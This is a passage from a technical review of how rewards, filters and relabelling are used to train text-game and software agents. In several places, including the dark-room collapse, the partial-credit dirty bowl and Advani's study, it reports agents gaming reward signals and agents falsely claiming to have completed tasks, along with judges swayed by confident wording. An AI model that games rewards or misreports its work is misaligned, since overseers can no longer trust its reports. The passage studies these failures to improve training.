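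The step limit makes more difference in practice. It is usually 50, but *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward only if the agent finishes within 40 steps. A run that completes the task in 45 steps is therefore labelled a failure in its training data, although it would be a success under the usual limit.

ALFWorld's hand-coded expert has clearer faults, since it fails some games that Chen and Chen's search script solves. These failures don't affect the success label, but they matter when developers treat the expert's commands as the right answers. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) drops the games that the expert failed. At some steps of the remaining games, it accepts a command if its verb and object class match the expert's. An agent that takes a different but equally good route can then get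 a false negative at that step, even though the game would have accepted the result.

### Answers and points in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld has more documented problems, and several involve the command "focus on". The command commits the agent to an object, though it sounds like a way to look at something closely. In a task to boil lead, the agent has to find the lead and focus on it before heating it. In a task with answer boxes, focusing on a box submits the answer. The prompt in *MemCompiler* (2026), a memory system for agents, warns that the command "is NOT an observation" and that choosing the wrong object ends the game with a score of −100, so an agent that misunderstands the command can lose all credit for sound work.

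The command also lets an agent submit an answer without doing the experiment. In a transcript from *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the task is to measure the melting point of water and focus on the red box if the melting point is above −10°C. The agent picks up a thermometer, then focuses on it and on the water, as instructed. Without taking a reading, it writes that water melts at 0°C and focuses on the red box.

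The answer is correct, so a label that checks only the box would be right if the task is to identify the box, but a false positive if the task is to measure. An unnamed substance would stop the agent from answering from memory, but the agent could still guess between two boxes.

The points for intermediate steps also have faults. Wang and colleagues, who built ScienceWorld, added the optional sub-goals, such as warming the substance by 10°C, to make rewards more frequent and to nudge agents towards standard solutions.

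*AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark for language agents, criticizes how the points are distributed. Completing the main sequence of sub-goals earns the full 100 points, while other required steps may earn only 1 point each. The main sub-goals are also unevenly spaced, so an agent can make a lot of progress with little change in its score. AgentBoard replaced these sub-goals with its own.

Partial credit can also hide large differences in how often agents finish. In Liu and colleagues' *From Outcomes to Steps*, the small model trained with GRPO averaged 31.7 points and completed 21.1% of the tasks. The same model trained with PPO averaged almost as many points, 29.3, but completed only 10.9%.

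The yes-or-no label can also be wrong. *ReflAct* (2025) reports that the success flag in both ScienceWorld and Jericho could be set when the agent had made little progress, and in Jericho even when it had died. A plausible explanation is that the flag, or the code that read it, treated the end of a game as a win. The paper instead counted a ScienceWorld task as successful at 0.7 of the full score and a Jericho task only at exactly 1.0. The ScienceWorld threshold excludes attempts that made little progress but may admit some that stopped short of the goal.

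Researchers also disagree about what a wrong answer should cost. *One STEP at a time* (2024) records the highest score the agent reached before the mistake. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, limits the penalty to −0.2 on a scale where full success is 1. Suppose an agent has earned 60 points and then focuses on the wrong object:

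| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Game score, as *MemCompiler* describes it | −100 out of 100 |
| *One STEP at a time* | 60 out of 100 |
| Deshpande's training reward | −0.2 out of 1 |
| Plain success label | 0 out of 1 |

The choice affects whether an agent learns to guess. Deshpande gives −0.15 to an attempt that ends without an answer, only slightly more than a wrong answer gets. An agent that has met every other requirement but doesn't know the answer therefore gets a higher expected reward by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above about 4%. That threshold would be 50% if a wrong answer were penalized as much as a right one is rewarded and giving no answer scored zero.

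### Paying for parts of a task

Developers add partial rewards because a small model may never reach the goal and so never earn a reward to learn from. Deshpande found that small models spent about 50 steps exploring ALFWorld and then gave up, and designed a reward that pushed them to handle objects:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the goal | 1.0 |
| Took an object, changed it (for example, cleaned it) and placed it | 0.35 |
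| Took and placed an object | 0.25 |
| Only took an object | 0.03 |
| At least 10 actions without taking or moving anything | −0.05 |

Loops and repeated commands reduce the reward further.

Each of these partial rewards also gives the agent a new way to score. In the task of cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet, an agent can earn 0.25 by putting a dirty bowl there, compared with 1.0 for completing the task. Because GRPO compares rewards within a group, even this small reward can have a large effect. If one attempt in a group of eight earns 0.25 and the other seven earn 0.03, the dirty bowl gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone real success would get. If another attempt in the group does complete the task, the dirty bowl's advantage falls to about +0.22. Partial credit therefore has the strongest effect while the agent is failing, which is when the developer wants it to help,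 but also when the group has no success to outweigh a bad habit.

Deshpande's check for goal completion can be wrong for a different reason, which is that the agents did not play the real game during training. A world model, which is trained to predict an environment's replies, generated the observations, and the software searched the transcript for evidence of success. If the world model's output wrongly states that a bowl is now clean, the transcript can pass the check even though the real game would have rejected the command. Such mistakes become more common later in an attempt. For the diffusion-based world model, the share of simulated states that passed a consistency check fell from 96.8% in the first five steps to 91.7% after step 25.

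Even so, the reward was good enough to train on. Deshpande tested the agents in the real ALFWorld, where a 1.2-billion-parameter model succeeded in 5.7% of games before training and 53.6% after it. Testing the final agents in the real engine makes this result credible, since a score from the world model could have risen because of the same errors the agents were trained on.

### How a prediction reward drove success to zero

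A partial reward can be far too small to matter on paper and still take over the training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded ALFWorld agents for predicting their next observation. Before each command took effect, the agent predicted where it would be, whether it would see objects, and whether the receptacle would be open or closed. A fixed rule compared the prediction with the real observation and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for step t was

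0.1 · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

so the agent gained when its predictions improved and lost when they got worse. Over a whole attempt, the gains and losses cancel except for the difference between the last score and the first. The total can never exceed 0.1, while completing the task paid 10.

The fault lies in how GRPO normalises rewards. Take a group of four attempts that all fail:

1. Each attempt gets 0 for the task, so the task reward doesn't distinguish between them.
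2. The prediction rewards differ slightly, for example 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08.
3. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.05, which leaves differences of at most 0.03.
4. It then divides by the standard deviation. This is also tiny, about 0.022, so the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

Making the prediction reward ten times smaller changes nothing, because the differences and the standard deviation shrink together. If λ is the size of the reward and s is an attempt's total change in prediction score, then

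(λs − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (s − s̄) / σₛ

and λ disappears. A single success prevents this. If the last attempt had also earned 10 for the task, the standard deviation would be about 4.3, and a difference of 0.02 between two failures would shift their advantages by only 0.005.

The actual runs were more extreme than this example. The software normalised the rewards of all the individual steps in a group together, up to 200 of them, so the small limit on each attempt's total gave no protection. Advantages in groups without a success reached between 5 and 9 in either direction. (Agents also lost 0.1 for an invalid command, but the runs with that penalty and no prediction reward did not collapse.)

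Training favored predictable situations, so the agent stayed with familiar ones and completed fewer tasks. This produced more groups without a success, where training depended almost entirely on prediction, so the preference for predictable situations grew. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 34.4% success after 25 training steps, began to decline around step 45, and fell to zero by step 85. By the end, it predicted its observations perfectly but used all 50 steps of every game without finishing any. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters ended the same way. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why creatures don't just sit in a dark room if, as some theories hold, their brains minimise surprise.

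Wang tested this explanation by removing one part at a time. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average success over the last six checks during training.

| Training set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, groups without a success dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
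| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4% |

Turning off the division, a single setting in the code, prevented the collapse, but when it was turned off 70 steps after a collapse, the agent didn't recover. The random reward also did a lot of harm, but it didn't drive success to zero, presumably because the agent couldn't earn more of it by changing its behavior. Most of these set-ups had one run each, so the difference between 49.5% and 52.6% means little. The evidence for the collapse is stronger, because it happened with prediction rewards of three sizes and, in ALFWorld, at all three model sizes.

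The fourth and fifth rows also show that the prediction reward had no measurable benefit even when it did no harm. Wang then trained the agent separately to imitate the correct predictions, without rewarding it for them, and success rose to 69.3%. But imitating predictions shuffled between situations gave 76.0%, so the gain evidently didn't come from learning how the household works. The coin-flip reward in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* had a similarly puzzling benefit.

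The success label was correct throughout these runs. In groups where every attempt failed, the added reward acted like a false positive, because it marked some failures as much better than others for a reason unrelated to the task. Such groups have no effect on the update when the reward is only the binary label, but they can affect it when a developer adds anything to that label, including Deshpande's 0.03 for picking up an object.

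### Labels from a model judge

Many tasks have no engine that can check the goal, so developers ask another model to estimate how far an attempt got. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the RewardPrediction benchmark to test such judges. It contains 2,454 trajectories: 672 from ALFWorld, 382 from ScienceWorld, 300 from TextWorld, 600 from WebShop and 500 from BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle. After every step, the judge reads the goal and the attempt so far and estimates progress between 0 and 1.

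The reference scores measure progress as t/T after step t of a successful T-step demonstration, and as zero throughout attempts made up of random actions. The researchers also added random steps at the start and end of the demonstrations, so that a judge can't do well just by counting steps.

They measure the error with the EPIC distance, which in this setting depends only on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the reference scores:

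D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none, and 1 if the judge's scores fall exactly when they should rise. The table shows this distance for three of the environments. The trained judges are versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Judge | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that rises steadily | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.536 |
| Trained on ALFWorld | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.414 |
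| Trained on ScienceWorld | 0.506 | 0.305 | 0.580 |
| Trained on all five environments | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted, no reasoning | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.316 |

A trained judge works well in the environment it was trained on and poorly elsewhere. In ScienceWorld, the judge trained on ALFWorld did worse than a score that simply goes up. Reasoning before answering lowered Qwen3-14B's error there considerably, to 0.371. Shen and colleagues cut error by a further 8% compared with prompted judges by having a language model list the objects and their properties, then comparing that list with the goal.

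A judge with a low distance can still produce wrong success labels. Correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so a judge could do very well even if it rates a failed attempt 0.8 just before the end and a finished one 0.9. A developer who counts every score above 0.7 as a success would then mislabel the failed attempt, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens. The reference scores are also crude, because they count opening an empty cabinet as the same amount of progress as finding the bowl.

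Model judges overrate actions relatively rarely in ALFWorld, where the game engine can check whether a task is done. *ReflexGrad* (2025) used a language model to score progress during play and found that the model overrated irrelevant actions in about 3% of some 8,000 calls. Runs of these errors accounted for 4 of the agent's 33 losses. The paper used the scores only to guide the agent and took its success rates from ALFWorld's own check. If a developer used the scores as rewards, training would make the overrated actions more common, and the 3% error rate would no longer hold.

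Judges do much worse when the agent claims to have finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied this outside text games, in simulated customer service (τ²-bench) and in tasks with personal apps such as email and shopping (AppWorld). Both use software to check the final state of a database. Of 1,730 failed customer-service attempts, 616 ended with the agent claiming that it had done the job. Agents made this claim in 45% to 47% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. In AppWorld, agents reported success in 75.8% of the failures in which they reported any outcome, although this covers only two agent designs that sometimes admit failure.

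Advani asked five language models to judge the customer-service attempts, using several prompts, and measured their accuracy by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Confident closing messages raised the judges' scores. Attempts that contained phrases such as "successfully" scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, whether or not the agent had completed anything.

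Removing those messages doesn't solve the problem. AppWorld agents write no closing message, so three of the judges were given only the sequence of app calls and had to distinguish false claims from admitted failures. The best AUROC was 0.54, and the judges tended to wrongly treat a long, busy sequence as a finished task.

Simple classifiers trained on word or call patterns scored 0.83 in customer service and 0.95 in AppWorld on tasks they had not seen. They are useful for deciding which attempts a person should review, but they would be risky as rewards. They learned to recognize false claims from today's agents, and an agent trained against them could raise its reward by changing its wording or calls without completing more tasks.

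Household games may be easier for a model to judge because the transcript explicitly records actions such as cleaning a bowl. The judge still has to find the relevant line or detect that it is missing, while ALFWorld's engine checks the bowl's state.

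## Filtering: which trajectories and steps to learn from

Rejection sampling fine-tuning keeps every successful attempt and drops every failure, which often works much better than not filtering. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate attempts mostly by GPT-4. The model succeeded at 61.0% of ScienceWorld tasks when trained only on the successful attempts, and 53.0% when trained on all of them. In WebShop, filtering raised the success rate from 37.2% to 46.4% with the full set of attempts, but made no difference with a quarter of the set (39.6% either way).

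### What the plain filter gets wrong

The filter accepts or rejects whole attempts, so it keeps the bad steps in successful attempts and discards the good steps in failed ones. Suppose an agent has to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. It finds a bowl at once and cleans it, but leaves it on the countertop. The filter discards the good search and the correct cleaning along with the final mistake.

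The table uses an invented set of 100 tasks, with eight attempts at each, to show how much the filter can skew the data towards easy tasks.

| Tasks | Chance of success per attempt | Share of all successes | Share if the developer keeps one success per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 78% | 58% |
| 30 medium | 40% | 21% | 34% |
| 20 hard | 5% | 2% | 8% |

Hard tasks make up a fifth of the set but account for only 2% of the successes. Keeping one success per task helps, but about 13 of the 20 hard tasks still have no example because all eight attempts at each of them failed.

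Lan and colleagues saw the same problem in WebShop. GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks, and roughly half of the rest stayed unsolved even after the smaller model began collecting its own successes. Many of these unsolved tasks required the agent to open the next page of results or search again, but the trained agent tended to pick one of the first products, presumably because the tasks it had learned from seldom required anything else. Making six attempts per task in each round instead of one helped little, raising the win rate from 52.0% to 53.6% in WebShop and from 61.5% to 62.5% in ScienceWorld.

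### Giving rejected commands no credit

Some bad steps are easy to find, because the game prints a fixed message when it rejects a command. Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, use this message to decide which steps of a successful attempt the model should copy. Their failed-action-aware objective, which training tries to maximise, is

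J = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(aₜ | history) · A(oₜ)

Here aₜ is the command at step t, oₜ is the game's reply and T is the number of steps. A(oₜ) is 0 if the reply is a known failure message and gₜ otherwise. The return gₜ is the sum of the rewards still to come. Since the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful trajectory, gₜ is 1 at every step of that trajectory. The plain filter uses gₜ for all steps, including those the game rejected.

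In one example, an agent has to put a book on a sofa. It visits the sofa, goes to a side table, takes a book, types "close sidetable 1", returns to the sofa and puts the book down. The fourth command returns "Nothing happens", so it gets a weight of 0 and the other five get 1. The weight of 0 does not penalize the rejected command, which stays in the history that the model reads when it learns the next step. The rule applies only to commands that the game rejects, so the first visit to the sofa still gets a weight of 1, although it achieved little.

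Kruengkrai and Yoshino also turn failed attempts into new training examples. They pair a failure with a clean success that has the same goal, possibly in a different room, and compare the two lists of commands. They then insert the commands that appear only in the failure into the successful record, each followed by an invented reply, "Nothing happens". For the goal of cleaning a butter knife and putting it on the dining table, the new record contains the successful commands plus three from the failure, such as "take knife 1 from countertop 1". The inserted commands get no credit, so the model learns only how to continue after them. The invented replies can be false, since the real game might well have let the agent go to the countertop.

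They tested both ideas on GPT-2 medium, a small model with 355 million parameters. In ALFWorld, it started from 42 expert demonstrations, then played ten rounds of 400 games and trained on its successes. The table gives averages over five runs. The first three columns of numbers are ALFWorld success rates, and the last is the average ScienceWorld score out of 100 on unseen tasks.

| Training | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms, goals in people's own words | ScienceWorld |
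|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 35% | 17% | 54.6 |
| Plain success filter | 76% | 68% | 37% | 59.4 |
| No credit for rejected commands | 82% | 76% | 44% | 60.5 |
| The same, plus altered failures | 87% | 78% | 55% | 61.3 |

The gains are much smaller in ScienceWorld, where successful attempts contained fewer rejected commands.

The ablations suggest that stopping the agent from copying rejected commands matters more than how this is done. In unfamiliar rooms, the agent solved 74% of the games when Kruengkrai and Yoshino deleted these commands from the data, 75% when they discarded every success that contained one, and 76% when they kept the commands visible but gave them no credit. The three methods were also within two points of each other on the goals phrased in people's own words.

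Training on the altered failures involved an extra round of training, so it should be compared with an extra round on ordinary successes. That extra round left the success rate in unfamiliar rooms at 76% and raised the rate on people's own wording from 44% to 48%. With the altered failures, the rates were 78% and 55%, so most of the benefit on the harder wording came from the new examples. This benefit depended on giving the inserted commands zero weight in training. When the model learned to copy those commands too, the rates fell to 73% and 49%. Extra training on unaltered failures gave even lower rates, 61% and 36%.

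### Finding the useful part of a failed attempt

An altered failure teaches the agent to carry on after a mistake, but the good steps in it are still lost. Lan and colleagues try to recover those steps from an expert's failures by checking whether they bring a weaker agent closer to success. In an invented case, GPT-4 has failed a task after 30 steps, and the method, Exploring Expert Failures (EEF), works like this:

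1. The smaller model attempts the task from the beginning and fails.
2. The developer restores the environment to five evenly spaced points in GPT-4's attempt, after steps 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and lets the smaller model finish from each.
3. The smaller model succeeds from steps 5 and 15 and fails from the other three.
4. GPT-4's first five steps evidently helped, so the model trains on them and on its own successful finish.
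5. Steps 6 to 10 seem to have done harm and steps 11 to 15 to have repaired it. The model therefore also trains on steps 11 to 15 and the finish that followed. Steps 1 to 10 stay visible in this example, but the model does not copy them.

To keep easy tasks from dominating, EEF uses at most one solution for each task and one recovery for each expert attempt. When there are several solutions, EEF uses the one with the fewest expert steps. Lan and colleagues tested EEF in WebShop and ScienceWorld, but not in ALFWorld. They gave the agents only win-or-loss feedback and banned ScienceWorld's teleport command. The table shows the win rates.

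| Training | WebShop, all recordings | WebShop, a quarter | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter, 6 attempts per task | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| EEF with GPT-4's failures | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| EEF with GPT-3.5's failures too | 62.0% | 50.0% | not tested |

The first two rows use the same number of attempts per task in each round, so extra sampling doesn't explain the difference between them. The third row uses 11 attempts. Agents trained with EEF also used the next-page and back buttons in more of their successes, which suggests the method recovered skills missing from the easy tasks.

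EEF still relies on the success label, so a lucky run can lead it to select the wrong steps. Suppose the smaller model has a 30% chance of success from every point, so the expert's steps make no difference. In 58% of such cases, it would fail from the beginning and succeed from at least one of the five later points. EEF would then train on expert steps that had contributed nothing. Several runs from each point would reduce this error but take more computation.

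### Do errors in the history cause failure?

Mistakes that stay in an agent's history might also affect its later decisions. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how much of each ALFWorld history consisted of rejected commands and the game's replies to them. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of attempts without any such text. Its success rate was between 11.7% and 16.7% when the history contained some such text but less than 40%, and 6.7% when it contained more. This doesn't show that the errors caused the failures, because a hard task can produce both, and an agent that is already failing has more time to make mistakes.

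To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues paused attempts a quarter or half of the way through and edited only the history, leaving the room and the number of remaining actions unchanged. They inserted one to three rejected commands with error messages in some copies, and neutral turns of the same length in others to measure the effect of a longer history. They also deleted the most recent errors from histories that already contained some. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unedited history.

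| Edit | A quarter of the way through | Halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 1 error | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Insert 1 neutral turn | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Insert 2 errors | −5.7 | −6.0 |
| Insert 2 neutral turns | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Insert 3 errors | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| Insert 3 neutral turns | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| Delete the last error | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Delete the last 2 errors | +20.0 | +13.6 |

Errors do 1.9 to 3.8 points more harm than neutral text. When Wang and colleagues inserted three errors, about two thirds of the loss came from the longer history. Even the full loss is far smaller than the gap of more than 23 points between attempts with and without naturally occurring errors, so much of that gap probably reflects task difficulty and the agent's own weaknesses. But some of the attempts with natural errors may contain many more than three.

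The large gains from deleting two errors are harder to interpret. Only histories with at least two errors qualify, so the set of attempts differs from the one used for single deletions. Some of these agents may have been repeating a rejected command, and the deletion could have broken the loop. Deletion also shortens the history, and the experiment has no control that deletes a matching amount of neutral text.

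These results support removing errors from an agent's context while it plays, if it has already learned what it needs from them. They are weaker evidence about removing errors from training data, because the edits were tested without retraining the model. An agent that never sees an error in training may cope worse when it makes one. Kruengkrai and Yoshino's agents did about equally well whether they trained with rejected commands visible or deleted, so neither choice is clearly better in ALFWorld.

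Wang and colleagues instead trained agents to make fewer errors. They calculated one advantage from task success and another from the share of commands that the game accepted, then combined the two:

A = (1 − λ) · A_success + λ · A_valid

In ALFWorld, with λ set to 0.17, Qwen3-8B averaged 41.4% success over three runs with this method and 31.2% with the success reward alone. The comparison is weak in one respect, because 23 updates of training on success alone had not improved on the untrained model's 31.4%.

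The second advantage also applies when all attempts at a task fail, so an agent could raise it by issuing safe, useless commands. The prediction reward in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* had the same weakness, and the decline there began only around update 45. Only longer runs could rule out a similar collapse here.

### Judging how the agent succeeded

A command can be valid but pointless, and the game's replies will not show this. Several recent filters therefore score the whole process of an attempt as well as its result, and keep only attempts that do well on both. These filters select among attempts at a task, whereas reward-variance filtering selects among tasks. Most of the evidence comes from software and computer-use agents, so it may not fully apply to text games.

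In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 155,144 successful attempts by a coding agent without a language model as judge. Their score combines seven simple measures and rises when, for example, the agent narrows its search to fewer files, does what it just said it would do, or changes its approach after an error. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on different sets of 1,024 successes and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

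| Successes used for training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Lowest process scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Highest process scores | 27.6% |
| Highest scores, lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
| Best according to GPT-4o | 28.4% |

Training on the best set improved the model and training on the worst set made it worse, even though all of these training attempts had passed their tests. The results for the shortest and length-matched sets show that the filter did more than pick short attempts. But Li and colleagues trained only one model per set, and the gap between the highest-scoring and random sets is 14 problems, so the evidence for the exact ranking is weak.

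*ClawTrack* (2026) uses a language model to judge each turn of attempts at office, travel and other computer tasks. Each turn gets the score

goal alignment × (0.4 · efficiency + 0.4 · use of information + 0.2 · checking of results)

and the filter keeps an attempt if its result is correct and its average turn scores at least 0.65. In one printed case, the agent got full marks for the task after eight turns of irrelevant searches. Its process score was 0.38, so this filter would drop it. Across all attempts, the correlation between process score and task success was 0.466. The two measures are clearly related, but the process score can still tell one success from another.

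### When a process filter removes the wrong things

A process filter can discard an agent's recovery from a mistake along with the mistake itself. Suppose an attempt has eight good turns that score 0.7 and two turns of a detour that score 0.1. Its average is 0.58, so *ClawTrack*'s threshold would exclude it even if the agent noticed the detour and corrected it well. The rubrics make some allowance for early exploration, which may prevent part of this loss. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) favors efficiency more strongly. For each software problem, it selects the shortest attempt whose process is good enough, then keeps it only if the final code passes the tests. It therefore passes over an attempt in which the agent made and repaired a mistake whenever a shorter attempt also has a good enough process.

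Li and colleagues may have run into this problem. Their score rewards agents for changing tools or files after an error, and the top-scoring training attempts averaged 0.83 on that measure. The model trained on them averaged only 0.19 in its own attempts, compared with 0.27 for the model trained on random successes. Perhaps the top-scoring attempts contained too few errors for the model to learn how to recover. Li and colleagues also excluded attempts longer than about 32,000 tokens, which they acknowledge may include useful examples of recovery.

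*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, warns that even the plain success filter can remove the exchanges that would teach a model to diagnose faults. Some developers now keep mistakes on purpose. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, retains a small share of attempts with errors that the agent later corrected or safely worked around. *AREX-2* (2026) selects whole attempts by their final result and by basic rules of conduct, but does not require each round to succeed. The model sees the failed rounds but trains only on the decisions that made progress, such as finding the cause of a failure and repairing it. Excluding the other decisions from training resembles Kruengkrai and Yoshino's zero weights and the masks that some hindsight methods put on irrelevant actions, but it applies to more than the commands an environment rejects.

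The filter may also select for tidy writing. Li and colleagues check whether an agent does what it wrote by looking for keywords and comparing them with the type of the next action. In a household game, an agent that writes "I will go to cabinet 4" and then goes there would pass such a check even if it had just searched cabinet 4. The check may still be useful, since the model solved only 23.0% of the problems when Li and colleagues left it out of the score. A language model that reads the whole attempt could detect the repeated visit, but confident closing messages swayed Advani's judges, so a judge may also rate fluent explanations above good moves.

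Filters can also narrow the data in less obvious ways. Li and colleagues rejected one candidate measure because 99.9% of the roughly 1,000 attempts that scored best on it shared a single pattern of behavior. The measure had looked acceptable when they compared successes and failures in pairs.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) filters attempts at command-line tasks with a judge that doesn't see the success label. The judge reads the full record of an attempt and checks whether the agent used the evidence it found, revised its plans and made real progress. It rejects successes that depended on leaked answers or forbidden shortcuts, and it can keep a failure that shows good diagnosis. The filter kept 2,852 of about 3,070 attempts. The agent that produced the data had a pass rate of 50% on a sample of 100 tasks, so if that rate held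 throughout, nearly half of the attempts in the training set were failures. Training on this set raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. The result shows that a training set with many failures can work well, but not how much the failures contributed.

If a stricter filter removes 60% of the attempts, the developer must either make fewer updates or repeat the remaining data more often, and both can affect the result. Li and colleagues controlled for this by using sets of equal size, with similar numbers of tasks and tokens. Kruengkrai and Yoshino controlled for it with extra training on ordinary successes.

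*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filters for agents that train other models. Selecting attempts only by the agent's behavior gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting only by outcome. But the outcome filter led to improvements in eight of the 12 test settings, and the behavior filter in seven. Unless both filters leave the same amount of training data, a difference in score could come from the amount of data as well as the choice of attempts.

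## Relabelling goals, actions and reasoning after the fact

Unlike filtering, which only selects among recorded attempts, relabelling changes the attempts before training, so even a failure can become a demonstration. Kruengkrai and Yoshino's altered failures are a simple example. Other methods use a language model to add another goal that the attempt happened to reach, a better action, or a reason for an action.

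The invented attempt below shows how these methods differ. An ALFWorld agent has to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet.

| Step | Reasoning | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowls are often in cabinets. | go to cabinet 4 |
| 2 | This is the bowl I need. | take bowl 1 from cabinet 4 |
| 3 | There may be a cloth in the drawer. | go to drawer 1 |
| 4 | I will look inside. | open drawer 1 |
| 5 | The fridge will clean the bowl. | go to fridge 1 |
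| 6 | Now I clean it. | cool bowl 1 with fridge 1 |
| 7 | The clean bowl can go here. | go to countertop 1 |
| 8 | The task is done. | put bowl 1 in/on countertop 1 |

The game runs until the step limit, and the label is 0. A developer can keep the commands and change the goal, keep the goal and replace some commands, or keep both and rewrite the reasoning.

### New goals for old attempts

Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), which Li, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Spinning Straw into Gold* (2026), changes the goal. It works like this:

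1. The agent attempts a task, and a larger language model reads the record. Its prompt lists ALFWorld's six types of goal and asks it to track where the agent is and what it is holding.
2. The model names every goal the attempt achieved, even if the agent also completed its original task. In the example, these are to cool a bowl and put it on the countertop, and simply to put a bowl on the countertop. If there are none, HSL discards the attempt.
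3. For each new goal, HSL cuts the record at the step that achieved it, and the model marks every command as relevant or irrelevant. For the cooling goal, steps 3 and 4 are irrelevant.
4. The agent trains on the record as a success at the new goal, but learns to produce only the relevant commands. The others stay visible in the history.

Easy goals turn up by accident more often than hard ones, so HSL samples the new demonstrations unevenly. The weight of each is

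w = (n/T)^0.8 · n

where n is the number of relevant commands and T is the number of all commands up to the goal. The first factor favors direct routes, and the second favors longer tasks. The cooling goal has six relevant commands out of eight and a weight of 4.8. The simpler goal has four out of eight and a weight of 2.3, so the agent trains on it about half as often.

Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter agent on a mixture of expert demonstrations and attempts relabelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar rooms for different numbers of expert demonstrations.

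| Training | 800 | 1,600 | All (over 3,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 55.2% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| With HSL | 83.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| HSL without masking irrelevant commands | 58.2% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
| HSL without reweighting | 80.0% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Relabelling only the final goal of failures | 67.9% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

With HSL, an agent trained on 800 demonstrations did better than one trained on the full set without it. With all the demonstrations, HSL raised the average over three runs from 75.9% to 96.3%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent trained on its own ordinary successes averaged only 57.5%. HSL helped less in WebShop, where an attempt can achieve only one goal, and raised the average score there from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100.

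Masking accounts for nearly all of the gain when demonstrations are scarce. Without it, HSL with 800 demonstrations solved only about four more of the 134 games than imitation alone. A weak agent often walks back and forth, and those steps are not worth copying even under a new goal. Relabelling only failures even hurt performance when the agent had the full set of demonstrations. Li and colleagues point out that a stronger agent fails less often and leaves less to relabel, but this doesn't explain why relabelling would make the agent worse rather than just help it less.

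Relabelling accidental successes also produces few examples of some goals. An agent rarely carries an object to a lamp and switches the lamp on by chance, so tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabelled data. The agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded at only about 55% of these tasks.

### When the new goal creates a flawed success

HSL assumes that recognising an achieved goal is easier than achieving one. Results on ALFWorld support this. The labelling model solved only 20.9% of the games in unfamiliar rooms when it acted as the agent, but 180 of the 200 labels that Li and colleagues checked by hand were correct. The other 20 were false positives. In one, the agent cools a tomato at the fridge and is still holding it, but the labeller records that the agent put a cool tomato in the fridge. An agent trained on this record learns to stop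 one step early. ALFWorld's engine could catch such mistakes, but HSL is designed not to rely on the environment's reward so that it can work where there is no reliable one.

A new label can be correct even when the agent's reasoning was wrong. The agent in the example cooled the bowl because it thought that a fridge cleans things. Relabelling turns this failed attempt at cleaning into a success at cooling. If the training data included the agent's sentences, the model would learn to write "The fridge will clean the bowl" when asked to cool a bowl. Li and colleagues' demonstrations avoid this problem because they contain only observations and commands, but for the same reason their results don't show how relabelling affects written reasoning.

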